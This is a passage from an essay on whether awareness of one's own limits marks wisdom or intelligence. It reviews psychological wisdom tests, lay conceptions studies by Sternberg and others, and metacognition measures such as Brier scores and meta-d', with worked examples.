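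*I'd want to know why. If someone at home is hurting her, she should leave today, and I'd ring social services. If it's a row about a boyfriend, she could stay with an aunt for a week while everybody calms down. But I've only heard her side. I don't know what her parents would say, so I wouldn't promise her anything yet.*

A rater might score it as follows:

| Criterion | What the rater finds | Score |
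|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Distinguishes danger at home from an ordinary family row | 4 |
| Procedural knowledge | Has a plan for each case, one of them temporary | 5 |
| Lifespan contextualism | Says almost nothing about her age, culture or history | 1 |
| Value relativism | Remembers that the parents may see things differently | 2 |
| Recognition and management of uncertainty | Sees that she has heard one side, and holds off promising | 5 |

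The average is a mediocre 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4. If the speaker had stopped after the part about the aunt, her scores might have fallen to 2 for uncertainty and 1 for values, lowering the average to 2.6. Most of that difference therefore comes from her admitting what she didn't know.

The rater doesn't check whether the speaker has judged her own knowledge correctly. The speaker might not realize that she knows nothing about what social services do, and her score for uncertainty would be the same. She might also say "I've only heard one side" because she has learned that sensible people say it. The test measures whether people acknowledge limits when they discuss a problem, not how accurately they can tell what they know.

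In Grossmann's test, people read a newspaper article about a conflict between social groups, such as tension between Tajiks and Kyrgyz immigrants, or a letter to an advice column about a private quarrel. They then say how they think the conflict will develop and why. Raters look for six things in the answers, including recognition of the limits of one's own knowledge.

How wisely people answer depends a good deal on how they approach the problem. Americans reason more wisely about American politics when they imagine themselves as Icelanders, and people reason more wisely about a problem when they imagine it happening to somebody else. So it would not be unusual for the headmaster to advise his neighbours better than himself. *Wisdom Reconsidered*, which followed people over time, also treats the features of wisdom as processes that change with the context. People who reported more distress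 than usual, and more effort to view their situation from a distance, also reported more of these features three months later. One answer to one dilemma may therefore be a poor measure of how often someone is aware of their limits.

### Asking people how wise they are

Performance tests are slow and expensive because somebody has to record, transcribe and score every answer. Questionnaires are much cheaper, but they rely on people to judge their own wisdom. Wise people may give themselves lower marks if they see their faults more clearly than others do, a problem psychologists call the modesty paradox. Socrates, who denied that he was wise, would have scored far below the politician he questioned, who believed himself wise.

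Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale tries to avoid the problem by asking indirectly. Some of its 39 statements may look harmless to less wise people, but agreeing with them lowers the score. One is "Ignorance is bliss". Another is that things often go wrong for them through no fault of their own, which would lower the scores of both the associate dean who blames the recession for his overspending and someone who really has had terrible luck and says so.

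These precautions don't entirely work. Dong and colleagues compared wisdom questionnaires with measures of social desirability, which are meant to detect people who describe themselves too favourably. Ardelt's scale correlated with these measures at 0.27, and the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory, which asks about inner peace and feeling connected to a greater whole, at 0.26. These correlations suggest that some people may be inflating their answers, but they don't prove it, because some people who describe themselves as considerate really are.

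In the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, developed by Justin Brienza and Grossmann's team, people first recall a recent conflict in detail, including when it happened and what they thought and felt. They then rate 21 statements about what they did, such as whether they double-checked that the other person's opinions might be correct. These are easier to answer honestly than a question about one's character, and scores had almost no correlation with social desirability (0.01). The scale still relies on memory, and people who never considered that they might be wrong may not remember the moment when they should have.

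Researchers have also adapted the scale in a way that changes what it measures. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, Chinese and American participants rated how useful each strategy would be in a relationship problem. Someone can sincerely rate checking whether her own view is wrong as very useful but never do it, just as many students rate spaced study highly and then cram.

Scores on these wisdom tests agree surprisingly little, and correlations between them rarely exceed 0.30. In one study, Ardelt's scale and another questionnaire, the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, correlated at 0.26. They therefore shared only about 7 per cent of their variance (0.26² ≈ 0.07), so a person who scores high on one may well score low on the other.

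Glück and Weststrate believe that wisdom tests disagree more because of how they measure wisdom than because of how they define it. They interviewed people about a serious conflict and another difficult event in their lives, then had independent raters score the transcripts on criteria from four models of wisdom. The four sets of ratings correlated at 0.70 to 0.80, although the same people's scores on the four original tests mostly correlated below 0.30. Glück and Weststrate compare wisdom researchers to the blind men in the Indian story, who each touch one part of an elephant and describe a different animal.

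This is encouraging, but there is another possible explanation. All the raters read the same transcripts, and a thoughtful, well-told story may make a good impression on any criterion. Raters who liked how someone described her divorce could have given her high marks for compassion and for managing uncertainty without much separate evidence of either.

### Wisdom scores and intelligence

Dong and colleagues combined the results of 16 articles and unpublished projects that measured both wisdom and intelligence. Performance tests of wisdom had an average correlation of 0.15 with intelligence. For questionnaires, the average was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. If awareness of one's limits is part of wisdom, these weak correlations are some reason to think that it isn't simply a by-product of intelligence.

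A correlation of 0.15 is small. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 55 out of 100 people with above-average intelligence will also have above-average wisdom scores, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The difference between performance tests and questionnaires is also largely to be expected, because people taking a performance test, like an IQ test, try to do their best on a hard problem, whereas people filling in a questionnaire report what they are usually like.

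The correlation between intelligence and wisdom also depends on which performance test researchers use. It was 0.22 for the Berlin test, but 0.08 for the Bremen test and 0.05 for Grossmann's, and the last two could easily be zero. Crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and vocabulary) correlated with wisdom at 0.21, while fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) correlated at only 0.07. Two of the five Berlin criteria are about knowledge, so people who have read and remembered more have an advantage. They may also express themselves better, which would help because raters can only score what people say.

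These figures suggest that intelligence helps people on the Berlin test more through knowledge than through awareness of limits. Scores on Grossmann's test, which has no criterion for factual knowledge, are hardly related to intelligence. But this inference is indirect, because the figures are for whole tests. The criterion for uncertainty might correlate with intelligence more or less strongly than the other criteria do.

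### The empty corner

Wisdom could require intelligence even if the two are only weakly correlated. If nobody of low intelligence is very wise but many intelligent people are foolish, the correlation would still be low. Glück and Scherpf's *Intelligence and wisdom* (2022) calls such a relationship "triangular".

A graph with a dot for each person, intelligence along the bottom and wisdom up the side, can show the difference between intelligence being necessary for wisdom and being sufficient for it. If intelligence is necessary, the top left corner will be empty, because no one will have low intelligence and high wisdom. The bottom right corner can be full, because intelligent people don't have to be wise. If intelligence were sufficient, the bottom right corner would be empty instead.

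Necessary condition analysis measures the size of the empty corner. Researchers draw a line, called the ceiling, along the upper left edge of the dots, and divide the empty area above it by the area of the whole graph:

*d* = empty area ÷ total area

Suppose that IQs in a study run from 80 to 140 and wisdom scores from 1 to 7. The ceiling rises in a straight line from a wisdom score of 4 at an IQ of 80 to a score of 7 at an IQ of 110. The empty triangle above it has an area of ½ × 30 × 3 = 45, and the whole graph has an area of 60 × 6 = 360. So *d* = 45 ÷ 360 = 0.125, which researchers usually count as a medium effect. The ceiling also shows the minimum IQ for each wisdom score above 4. In this example, nobody scores 5.5 for wisdom with an IQ below 95, or 7 with an IQ below 110, but even an IQ of 140 doesn't guarantee a high wisdom score.

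Dong and Fournier applied this method to 298 people in 2022 and found that intelligence was necessary for high scores on performance tests of wisdom. That fits the threshold Glück and Weststrate proposed. It also helps reconcile the low correlation between intelligence and wisdom with most people's belief that the wise must be reasonably intelligent.

The corner can be empty by chance, though, because few people have extreme scores. Suppose intelligence and wisdom are unrelated, one person in six has low intelligence, and one in fifty scores very high for wisdom. In a sample of 298, we would expect about one person with both (298 × 1/6 × 1/50 ≈ 1), and more than a third of such samples would contain no one with both. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the scores many times and seeing how often an equally large gap appears by chance.

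A gap that passes this check still has more than one explanation. People may need some intelligence to be wise, or they may need it to give an articulate answer to a stranger's question about a 15-year-old. A farmer with little schooling, whose neighbours have relied on his judgment for decades, could belong in the empty corner but never appear there because he doesn't talk the way raters reward.

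The same method could in principle show whether wisdom requires awareness of one's limits. Researchers would need to measure that awareness separately and then look for people who are wise without it. They could not use existing wisdom scores unchanged, because those scores already include points for that awareness.

### Points for humility

Using wisdom scores as evidence that awareness of limits belongs to wisdom would be circular, because the marks for acknowledging limits raise those scores by themselves. The effect can be large. Suppose that the five Berlin criteria had nothing to do with one another, and that scores on each varied equally. The correlation between the score for uncertainty and the average of all five would still be

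1 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.45

which is three times the correlation between intelligence and performance tests of wisdom. One would get the same result by replacing the uncertainty criterion with shoe size, suitably rescaled.

Defenders of the tests can reply that people who have never seen the criteria tend to make similar judgments. In Glück and Weststrate's interview study, untrained students rated the transcripts by their own ideas of wisdom, and their ratings correlated above 0.60 with the ratings on each of the four models. So the psychologists have not just invented their own meaning for the word. But the students judged whole transcripts, and could have admired someone's kindness or good sense without noticing whether she admitted ignorance. Even if they did notice, their approval would show what people think wisdom is, and they might be mistaken.

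A second reply is that wisdom scores predict things outside the tests, such as living well, but the evidence for this is weak for performance tests. Dong and colleagues found that scores on these tests correlated at 0.08 with pleasure and satisfaction in life and at 0.11 with measures of growth, purpose and similar kinds of well-being. Questionnaire scores had much higher correlations, at 0.33 and 0.38, but people were describing both their own wisdom and their own well-being, and someone inclined to see herself in a good light will do so on both forms. All these correlations are for total wisdom scores, so they don't show that awareness of limits contributed anything.

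Researchers could do better by leaving the uncertainty criterion out of the total and checking whether people who score well on it also score well on the other four. If so, awareness of limits would be a sign of the other qualities the test measures. Ideally, a different rater would score each criterion, so that a good general impression didn't raise all the scores.

Even this would not show that awareness of limits is *part* of wisdom. Glück and Weststrate justify including each component by citing how ordinary people describe the wise, whether other models include it, and how measures of it correlate with existing wisdom tests. These are sensible checks, but other researchers built those models and tests partly on the same assumptions. Intelligence tests have the opposite problem, since their designers left self-assessment out, but in both cases the designers had to decide what to count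 before they had any scores.

The tests are still useful for other questions. For example, researchers who define wise reasoning to include intellectual humility can test whether people reason more wisely about a friend's problem than about their own, because the definition doesn't determine the answer.

### Is it practical wisdom?

Swartwood goes further in *Can we measure practical wisdom?* (2020), arguing that we have no reason to think any of these tests measures practical wisdom. By practical wisdom he means a reliable grasp of what one ought to do, all things considered, in particular situations.

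Swartwood begins with chess, where researchers studying what makes someone good at the game can use tournament ratings to see who wins. Performance on memory tasks correlates only weakly with these ratings, while the ability to choose the best move in a given position correlates much more strongly. Without the ratings, researchers could not have known which of these was the better test of chess skill.

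Teaching is a closer comparison, because good teaching depends heavily on the situation. A large American study randomly assigned students to more than 3,000 teachers. A measure based partly on how each teacher's earlier students had done predicted how much the new students would achieve. Trained raters also watched videos of lessons and rated them for good practices such as engaging the students and giving useful feedback, but these ratings did not correlate significantly with students' gains. Good teachers surely give useful feedback, but a critical remark can motivate one student and crush another, and a teacher can't work out from a general description of good practice which remark to make.

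Swartwood thinks the criteria for wisdom are general in the same way. He quotes a highly rated Berlin answer about a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married. The speaker points out that the girl might be terminally ill, might just have lost her parents, or might live in another culture. A wise person could have given this answer, but so could a clever undergraduate who had worked hard in an anthropology course.

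One of his own examples concerns Maryam, a teacher who suspects that a friend's three-year-old son is autistic. The friend distrusts psychologists and has made clear that she doesn't want Maryam's opinion. Maryam can remind herself that she is not a psychologist, imagine how her friend feels and look for a compromise, and raters would give her credit for all three. She still has to decide whether to speak. Because she knows her limits, she might keep quiet, and the boy could miss help he needs early. For the same reason, she might instead suggest an assessment by someone who knows more than she does. A test that gives her credit for knowing her limits doesn't distinguish the better decision from the worse.

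Swartwood accepts that wise people probably need the qualities the tests measure. He denies that these qualities are "components" of practical wisdom, but he uses that word only for features that distinguish experts from novices. By his definition, knowing the rules is not a component of skill at chess, since beginners know them too, though most people would say it is part of knowing how to play. His argument therefore allows that awareness of one's limits may be part of wisdom, or a condition for it. It casts more doubt on treating this awareness as a sign of wisdom, because many unwise people may have it too.

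Psychologists could reply that they are studying a different kind of wisdom from the philosophers. Swartwood thinks this would be a pity, since most people, including many psychologists, expect wisdom to help with actual decisions. He also doubts that psychologists will invent a better test, because he thinks no set of rules could specify the right decision in every situation, so wisdom has no clear standard of success like checkmate in chess. He would rather they kept studying wisdom without trying to measure it, much as biologists can explain how the platypus evolved without being able to predict which creatures will evolve next.

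This may be too much to ask of a test. We don't need rules for every situation to recognise that some decisions were bad, and researchers could collect cases in which well-informed people agree about this afterwards. Doctors review deaths and complications in a similar way. Swartwood could answer that wisdom shows in hard cases, where people are less likely to agree. But a test that only separated very poor judgment from fair judgment would still be better than one that didn't involve decisions.

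McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjánsson (2025), in *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?*, are more optimistic. They tested a questionnaire designed to measure *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, on large representative samples from Britain and the United States. They expected to find four components: noticing what matters morally in a situation, having suitable emotions, wanting to be a good person, and deciding between virtues that conflict. Their analysis produced ten components instead. None of the original four is awareness of one's limits as such, although a person with well-trained emotions may notice that she has misjudged a situation and talk herself out of her first reaction.

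People's scores were stable over two months, and those with higher scores were flourishing more at the end of that time. This partly meets Swartwood's demand, since Aristotle thought that practical wisdom was what enabled people to flourish. But it doesn't show that the high scorers made better decisions. McLoughlin and his colleagues open their article with the dilemma of whether to report a friend at work for an inappropriate remark about female colleagues. Someone who reported the friend might be doing the right thing and still be miserable for the next two months.

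## What do ordinary people take it to be a sign of?

Psychologists and philosophers took the words "wise" and "intelligent" from everyday speech, and a theory of wisdom that didn't fit anyone people call wise would be a theory of something else. How people use these words is therefore evidence of what they mean, though not conclusive evidence, because a whole community can be wrong about something it has a word for. English speakers used to call whales fish, and they found out otherwise by studying whales. Sternberg (2012) similarly writes in *The Concept of intelligence* that all of us have some conception of intelligence, but nobody knows for certain what it is.

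### Admitting mistakes and being on time

Robert Sternberg's own theory of intelligence includes monitoring one's thinking. In *People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, Sternberg (1980) describes how he and his colleagues asked commuters at a railway station, shoppers at a supermarket and students in a college library to list behaviour typical of intelligence or of its absence. Mauthe (1989) reports in *An Investigation of the Content and Context of Social Intelligence* that these 186 people listed 170 characteristics, and that another 122 laypeople and 140 experts on intelligence then rated 98 of them by how characteristic each was of an "ideally intelligent person".

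The researchers looked for groups of characteristics whose ratings rose and fell together. They found three, which they called practical problem-solving ability, verbal ability and social competence. "Admits mistakes" belonged to social competence, along with being sensitive to other people's needs, not making snap judgments, and being on time for appointments.

So people do associate admitting mistakes with intelligence, but with its social side, whereas Binet treated self-criticism as part of solving the problem itself. The other traits on the list are also a reason for caution. One objection to Sternberg's broad definition of intelligence was that it might include punctuality, and these raters did include it. Perhaps they think punctual people are more intelligent. Or perhaps, when asked to imagine an *ideally* intelligent person, they imagined someone who also had good manners.

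Admitting a mistake isn't quite the same as knowing one's limits. Someone can know that she made a mistake and still blame her assistant, but other people see only her behaviour.

What people count as intelligence also depends on their age and the age of the person they are judging. In a study by Yussen and Kane that Mauthe reviews, younger schoolchildren associated intelligence more with social behaviour, and older ones with academic knowledge. In another, by Berg and Sternberg, social competence was one of the three main groups of characteristics adults used to describe an intelligent 50-year-old, but not an intelligent 30-year-old. If admitting mistakes goes with social competence, people may be more likely to see it as intelligent in someone middle-aged than in someone younger.

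### The same behaviour on two lists

The most direct evidence comes from a later study, *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (Sternberg, 1985). Thirty adults from New Haven, Connecticut, rated, from 1 to 9, how characteristic 156 kinds of behaviour were of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. The ratings for intelligence and wisdom correlated at 0.75, so people usually thought that behaviour typical of one was also typical of the other. The ratings for creativity correlated at only 0.33 with those for intelligence and 0.27 with those for wisdom.

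Sternberg then took the 40 behaviours with the highest ratings for each quality and gave each set to 40 Yale students. He asked them to sort the behaviours into piles that were likely to go together in a person, but didn't tell them what the set had in common. From the piles he worked out which behaviours people see as closely related, and he gave each group a name. Several of the behaviours concern limits or mistakes:

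| Quality | Behaviour | Sternberg's name for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Acts within their physical and intellectual limitations, and knows them | Practical problem-solving ability |
| Wisdom | Acts within their physical and intellectual limitations | Judgment |
| Wisdom | Isn't afraid to admit a mistake, corrects it and learns from it | Sagacity |
| Creativity | Tends not to know their limitations, and attempts what others think impossible | Nonentrenchment (freedom from convention) |

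Acting within one's limits was among the top 40 of 156 behaviours for both intelligence and wisdom, so ordinary usage doesn't assign it to only one of them. Admitting a mistake is more closely associated with wisdom, since it isn't among the behaviours Sternberg reports for intelligence, although his earlier raters had included it under intelligence.

The item about limitations covers both recognising a limit and working within it, so we can't tell which one people had in mind when they rated it highly. They may have been thinking of someone sensible enough not to try lifting a piano alone, which takes very little insight.

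In the intelligence set, though, students put knowing one's own limits near setting attainable goals, telling correct answers from incorrect ones and being able to switch to another procedure. In the wisdom set, they put it near being sensible, thinking before speaking and taking the long view. This would fit the idea that one form of the ability belongs to intelligence and another to wisdom, but the nearby behaviours were bound to differ somewhat because the students were sorting two different sets.

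People counted *not* knowing one's limits as a sign of creativity, which sets that entry apart from the others. The brilliant surgeon who never calls for help might strike them as creative, though perhaps not if something went wrong. That item is ambiguous too, since people probably admire the attempt at the impossible rather than the ignorance of limits, and someone could make the attempt knowing that she was likely to fail.

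Sternberg also sent questionnaires to professors of art, business, philosophy and physics. The business professors' idea of a wise colleague came closest to Socrates's, as it included knowing what one does and does not know, understanding the limitations of one's own recommendations, and knowing when not to act. The philosophers emphasised balanced judgment, fundamental questions, resistance to fads and the avoidance of jargon, but Sternberg doesn't mention awareness of ignorance in his summary of their views. This doesn't show that philosophers care less about it than business professors do, because each field rated a different list of behaviours, drawn up by its own members, and most of the professors he wrote to didn't reply.

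### Smart, humble and all-knowing

Thirty years later, *Implicit Theories of Intellectual Virtues and Vices* (Samuelson, Jarvinen and colleagues, 2015) used similar methods to compare popular ideas of the wise person, the intellectually humble person and the intellectually arrogant person. For the study, 355 adults recruited online each listed ten characteristics of one of the three. Another 335 people rated the resulting descriptions from 1 ("almost never") to 7 ("almost always").

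People wrote down "smart" most often for all three, and "intelligent" was in the top ten for each. Samuelson and colleagues infer that, in the popular view, the humble and the arrogant differ in how they use their intelligence. If so, people don't take awareness of limits to be a sign of intelligence, because they picture the arrogant as no less smart than the humble. But the question may have encouraged this answer. Someone who reads "intellectually arrogant" will probably picture a conceited professor rather than a conceited fool, and might not think of the politician whom Socrates questioned.

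Wisdom and humility were much closer to each other than either was to arrogance. After merging synonyms and dropping rare answers, the researchers had 108 descriptions of the wise person and 101 of the humble person, and 46 appeared on both lists. The wise and the arrogant person shared only seven. People also gave higher ratings to the descriptions that wisdom and humility shared than to those that applied to only one of them, which suggests that the shared descriptions are central to both ideas. One of these, "admits mistakes", had an average rating of 5.59 for the wise person.

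That is a high rating, but about 40 other descriptions of the wise person scored as high or higher, including "intelligent" at 6.08 and "learns from mistakes" at 6.02. "Humble" scored only 5.24, barely above "all-knowing" at 5.13. These raters seem to have found knowing everything almost as natural in a wise person as humility, whereas Socrates thought that only a god was really wise.

Neither list includes knowing one's limits or knowing what one doesn't know. A few of the 117 people who described a wise person may have mentioned it, since the researchers discarded answers that fewer than three people gave and could have merged others into "humble". But it can't have been among the first things many people thought of. Sternberg's raters endorsed a statement about limitations when they saw it on a questionnaire, which is easier than thinking of it themselves. Glück and Weststrate, who collected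 descriptions of wise behaviour from many studies of popular opinion, found similar ideas, such as recognising uncertainty, taking advice, and knowing when not to give it. They also found trusting one's intuition, taking control of situations, and being willing to take risks.

Even the popular idea of intellectual humility is less about knowing one's limits than philosophers might expect. After "humble" itself, the highest-rated traits were "not a showoff" (5.97) and "doesn't brag" (5.94). The researchers added "accurate self-assessment" to the list themselves because theorists considered it important, but it scored 4.96, below "courteous" and "well-mannered". Two of the researchers, Church and Barrett, define humility by accuracy. They could reply that ordinary people notice boasting because it is visible, but can't easily observe whether someone else's self-assessment is accurate.

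### What an admission tells the listener

People often fear that asking for help will make them look less able. The surgeons Novick and her colleagues interviewed worried about their image as competent practitioners. Son and Hausman imagine a student who is confused by a lecture but doesn't raise her hand because she is afraid her teacher and classmates will find out she is "not smart". They conjecture that this fear may be worse for students from some minority groups, who may already feel different from their classmates. Teachers do seem to reward confidence. Mauthe reports that when the psychologist Fry asked Canadian and American teachers what intelligent students were like, "is self-confident" was one of the characteristics that emerged.

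The student's fear isn't irrational, because an admission of doubt is some evidence of ignorance. Suppose that half the doctors in a hospital can identify a certain rash. Of those who can, 80 per cent sound sure when they name it. Of those who can't, 40 per cent sound sure anyway. A patient who knew these figures could work out how far to trust each kind of doctor:

P(can identify it | sounds sure) = 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.20) ≈ 0.67

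P(can identify it | sounds unsure) = 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.25

So the patient should think less of an unsure doctor's knowledge of rashes, however honest the doctor is.

If a biopsy shows that two doctors, one sure and one unsure, were both wrong, the patient has good reason to prefer the unsure one next time. Both were equally ignorant, but the unsure doctor had noticed, which is much the same reason Socrates thought himself wiser than the politician. If the biopsy shows that both were right, the patient has reason to prefer the sure doctor, because the unsure one underrated what he knew. A listener therefore learns little about a person's self-knowledge from an admission of ignorance without finding out whether the ignorance was real.

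Listeners may not be this careful, and knowing how things turned out can also mislead them. Glück and Weststrate report that when people describe times they acted wisely, the stories typically end well, and a good outcome even seems to be necessary for them to consider their behaviour wise. But Glück and Weststrate think that wise behaviour can fail, since some situations have no good way out. If a surgeon calls for help at the right moment and the patient dies anyway, people who judge by outcomes may not give him credit for knowing his limits.

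The same admission might also affect a person's reputations for intelligence and wisdom differently. In another of his experiments, Sternberg gave 40 adults 54 imaginary letters of recommendation, each describing someone in four to six sentences, such as "She thinks quickly". He predicted how intelligent or wise the person would seem by averaging the earlier ratings of the behaviours in the letter. His predictions correlated with the adults' judgments at 0.89 for intelligence and 0.96 for wisdom.

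If people do average in this way, mentioning a good quality can lower someone's rating. Suppose a letter mentions four behaviours that each score 8 for intelligence and 6 for wisdom, and the referee adds that the candidate admits her mistakes, which scores 6.5 for intelligence and 7.5 for wisdom. Her predicted intelligence falls from 8 to 7.7, while her predicted wisdom rises from 6 to 6.3. Such a split would be unusual, though, because ratings of intelligence and wisdom correlated at 0.94 across the 54 letters. People hardly distinguished between the two when judging a particular person. Reading a referee's praise for admitting mistakes is also different from hearing someone say "I don't know".

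### From typical to essential

Participants in these studies mostly rated how *characteristic* something is, a word as ambiguous as "marker". Flying is highly characteristic of birds, even though penguins can't fly. Someone might give "acts within own limitations" a high rating because she thinks it is part of wisdom, because she thinks nobody could be wise without it, or because the wise people she has met happened to be like that. The ratings don't show which reason she had. But they are evidence against the claim that the everyday meaning of "intelligent" excludes awareness of limits, or that only the meaning of "wise" includes it.

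To check whether popular conceptions are wrong, Sternberg had 30 adults describe themselves on the questionnaires, measured how closely each matched the popular ideals of an intelligent person and a wise person, and gave them standard tests. People who resembled the ideally intelligent person did better on a nonverbal intelligence test (r = 0.48). Resemblance to the ideally wise person did not correlate with that test (−0.01), but it did correlate with two tests of social intelligence (0.38 and 0.46). People therefore seem to mean different things by "intelligent" and "wise", even though their ideals overlap so much.

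This gives some support to the popular conceptions as wholes, but not to any single item in them. A person's resemblance to the ideal depended on dozens of behaviours, and the correlation might have been just as high if Sternberg had left out the one about limitations. The estimates are also rough, because they come from only 30 people. The true correlation between resemblance to the wise ideal and scores on the intelligence test could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.37 to 0.35.

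Sternberg's participants were also all American, and he warns that other cultures have quite different ideas of intelligence. According to Mauthe, the psychologist Wober found that in Uganda the Baganda tended to associate intelligence with mental order, while the Batoro tended to associate it with mental turmoil. A person full of doubts about her own thinking might look unintelligent to the Baganda but not to the Batoro.

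To learn more about what the words mean, researchers could tell one group about a brilliant surgeon who never realises that she needs help and another group about an equally brilliant surgeon who does, then ask both groups whether the surgeon is intelligent and whether she is wise. If people called both surgeons intelligent but only the second one wise, that would be good evidence that they treat awareness of limits as a condition for wisdom but not for intelligence. A high rating on a list of admirable qualities can't show this, because the people who made the list were describing someone who had all of them.

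## How can awareness of limits be measured apart from ability?

To compare how well people know their limits, researchers need a score that doesn't simply rise with ability. They usually ask people questions, have them say how sure they are of each answer, and compare their confidence with the results. Some ways of making that comparison would favour the brilliant surgeon over the average one simply because more of her operations succeed.

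### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 questions and say how likely each answer is to be right. Ana gets 60 right. She gives 60 of her answers a 90 per cent chance of being right, and 54 of them are. She gives the other 40 a 15 per cent chance, and 6 of them are right. Ben gets 90 right and gives every answer a 99 per cent chance.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often a person is right. Ana's is perfect, because she got 54 of 60 answers right when she was 90% confident and 6 of 40 right when she was 15% confident. Ben is overconfident by nine percentage points. Discrimination is being more confident when right than when wrong. Ana discriminates well, but Ben doesn't discriminate at all, so his confidence wouldn't help anyone find his ten mistakes.

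People can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and the reverse is also possible. If Ana had said 60 per cent on every question, she would have been perfectly calibrated without having any idea which answers were wrong. She would have discriminated perfectly but been badly calibrated if she had said 51 per cent whenever she was right and 50 per cent whenever she was wrong.

Ana knows her limits better than Ben on both counts, yet a common way of grading confidence puts Ben ahead. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better:

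Ana: (54 × 0.10² + 6 × 0.90² + 6 × 0.85² + 34 × 0.15²) ÷ 100 = 0.105

Ben: (90 × 0.01² + 10 × 0.99²) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.098

To see why Ben wins, we can split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

The calibration error is the squared gap between each level of confidence and the share of answers that were right at that level, averaged over all the questions. Discrimination is the squared gap between that share and the person's overall share of right answers, averaged in the same way. Ana's discrimination is 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × (0.15 − 0.60)² = 0.135. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall share of right answers, so it does not depend on confidence.

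| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.135 | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240 | 0.105 |
| Ben | 0.09² ≈ 0.008 | 0 | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.090 | 0.098 |

Ana's better calibration and discrimination improve her score by 0.143 relative to Ben's, but her uncertainty term is 0.150 worse because she got fewer questions right. The uncertainty term improves as the share of correct answers moves away from half in either direction. Someone who got only 10 answers right and said 10 per cent every time would score 0.09 and beat them both. But on a test where most people get more than half the answers right, the term gives abler people an advantage.

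The Brier score is still useful, since a patient who wants a correct diagnosis may sensibly prefer Ben. But it is the wrong score for judging which of the two knows their limits.

### Allowing for ability

Researchers could ignore the other two parts and look only at discrimination. One measure, AUROC2, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ana scores 0.875, and Ben scores 0.5, the score expected from random confidence ratings.

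Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* that ability affects discrimination too. Suppose people have to say which of two circles contains more dots. Someone with sharp eyes sees a clear difference on some trials and hardly any on others, which gives her good grounds for being sure or unsure. Someone with poor eyesight sees much the same blur each time, so even with perfect insight into what he sees, he has less evidence for judging when he is likely to be right.

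Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise, offers a remedy. It begins by measuring ability:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

In the dots task, the hit rate could be how often a person says "left" when the left circle has more dots, and the false-alarm rate how often she says "left" when the right circle does. The function *z* turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A hit rate of 84 per cent gives a *z* of about 1 and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent gives about −1, so her *d*′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Someone who only guesses has a *d*′ of 0.

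The next step is to express her confidence in the same units. Researchers take her actual ratings and work out what *d*′ would have produced them if she had lost none of the information behind her answers by the time she rated her confidence. This figure is meta-*d*′, and dividing it by her real *d*′ gives her metacognitive efficiency:

metacognitive efficiency = meta-*d*′ ÷ *d*′

An efficiency of 1 means her confidence reflects all the information she used to answer, and 0 means it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

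*Contested science* (Said, Fischer and Anders, 2021) gives the example of two people who both have a *d*′ of 2 but whose meta-*d*′ is 1.9 and 1.2, so their efficiencies are 0.95 and 0.60. Suppose a third person is worse at the task, with a *d*′ of 1.2 and a meta-*d*′ of 1.2. Her confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than the second person's does, but her efficiency is 1 because she has made full use of the little information she had. In this respect she is like the average surgeon who can tell when an operation is becoming too difficult for him.

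Dividing meta-*d*′ by *d*′ matters. Said and colleagues asked 354 people to read short summaries of evidence about climate change and nanotechnology, say which way each one pointed, and rate their confidence. Meta-*d*′ correlated with *d*′ at 0.41 for climate change and 0.38 for nanotechnology. Meta-*d*′ alone would therefore measure not only insight but also, to some extent, how well people had understood what they read.

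### What the ratio misses

Somatori and Kunisato (2022), in *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence*, list several drawbacks of this approach. It requires a task with two options, which excludes Ana's test. On a two-option question she should never be only 15 per cent sure, since a guess is right half the time. The approach also assumes that the evidence varies equally for both options, which is often untrue. Finally, researchers usually have to collect confidence ratings on a scale with only a few levels, although people can report confidence on a continuous scale.

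The ratio becomes erratic when someone is barely better than chance. If her *d*′ is 0.05, an error of 0.1 in estimating her meta-*d*′ changes her estimated efficiency by 2. Mazancieux and colleagues excluded from one analysis nine people whose *d*′ was below 0.10 on at least one task.

Efficiency also doesn't include calibration. A surgeon who always felt slightly less sure before the operations that go badly would have excellent efficiency, but she might never feel less than 95 per cent sure and so never call for help. Researchers have to measure calibration separately, which depends on people understanding the confidence scale. Mazancieux and colleagues planned to subtract each person's performance from her confidence, but dropped the idea because they had told people that 0 per cent meant a guess, and a guess on a two-option question is right 50 per cent of the time. They used average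 confidence instead, which shows how confident each person tends to be but not whether she is overconfident.

Somatori and Kunisato propose an alternative that works with any number of options and a continuous scale. They first estimate the chance that a given person will get a given question right from her ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, *b*:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

If a person's ability exceeds a question's difficulty by 1, her chance of answering correctly is about 73 per cent, and ideally she would rate her confidence at 73. The model allows for a constant tendency to rate too high or too low, then gives her an awareness score based on how closely her ratings cluster around the ideal. In an experiment with 78 students, awareness scores did not correlate with ability, but those from a general knowledge test correlated positively with those from a picture memory test.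 A second experiment gave similar but weaker results.

The score does seem to be separate from ability, but it can penalise self-knowledge. A student who is poor at geography may still be certain of Mongolia's capital because she grew up there. She should give a confidence of 100, but the model predicts a low number because people of her ability usually miss that question. Someone who gave 100 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one would score badly, even though she had distinguished between them perfectly.

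### Guessing one's score and knowing Queen Alberta

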